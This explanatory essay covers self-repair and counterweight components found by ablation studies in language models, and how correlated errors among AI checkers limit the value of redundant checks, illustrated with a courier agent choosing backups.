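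Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Perhaps 30% of it came from a step that divides the running total of the components' outputs by its size. Removing a component usually makes that total smaller, so the division gives the remaining outputs more weight. This compensates for the loss without any other component taking over the missing one's function.

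Much of the rest may also be ordinary operation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models as they judged whether statements were true. Instead of only removing a key signal, they varied its strength λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). A true backup should stay idle until the signal becomes weak and then switch on. Most of the later units they measured instead followed a straight line:

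E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is a unit's contribution to the model's answer, "own" is the part that does not depend on the key signal, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, which makes them counterweights. Suppose a component adds 1 to a score and a counterweight subtracts 70% of whatever that component adds. Removing the component then lowers the score by only 0.3, even though no other component has switched on.

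Neighbouring layers often partly cancel each other's output in undamaged models too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in five of seven model families. It was absent early in training and developed as the models learned to predict text.

Some components may still act as real backups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one at a time, ten components that retrieve information from earlier text. The counterweights' effect fell almost to zero, but other components also increased their contribution. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to measure how much a single backup compensates. The main components are removed twice, the second time with the suspected backup held fixed so that it cannot respond. The difference in performance between the two runs shows how much performance the backup restores.

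Even a real backup of this kind is not a strategy of the agent. An agent selects a strategy because of what it expects to happen, so a deliberate backup should change when the risks change. Training sets these connections, and they stay the same whether the model is planning a delivery or completing a sentence about baseball. They also compensate for damage that doesn't occur in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that the connections might have helped during training, if training sometimes broke components by accident.

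Self-repair also gives little protection against the mistakes discussed above, because it tends to restore the answer the model was already going to give, whether or not that answer is right.

### What real backups would have to vary

An optimiser that needed real backups would have to vary whatever could make them all fail together. Changing an AI checker's prompt does little to achieve this. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product data, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. But using models from different companies is not always enough, since Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between three Gemini models.

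Larger differences in method should help more. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) recommends combining models with different training, human review and checks that follow fixed rules. A program that looks up whether a street exists may be less capable than a language model, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes. The experiments on software and cheating also suggest that someone should resolve ambiguities in the specification before several agents work from it, and that agents meant to check one another should reach their own conclusions before they see anyone else's.

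Such differences can be very valuable. When the courier agent's copies of a document failed independently, a penalty of 0.005 per copy made three the best number. If half of each copy's failures had a shared cause, a third copy would add only 0.0025 to the probability of success, which is less than the penalty, so the agent should stop at two. Replacing the second copy with an equally reliable route that avoided the shared cause would raise the success rate from 94.7% to 99%. The agent should accept a penalty up to nine times as large for that route as for another copy.

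Some shared causes of failure lie in the optimiser itself. If the courier agent has misread the address, the van, the cyclist and every other backup it sends will go to the wrong building. The agent therefore needs a check that does not depend on its own reading, such as asking the customer to confirm the address.
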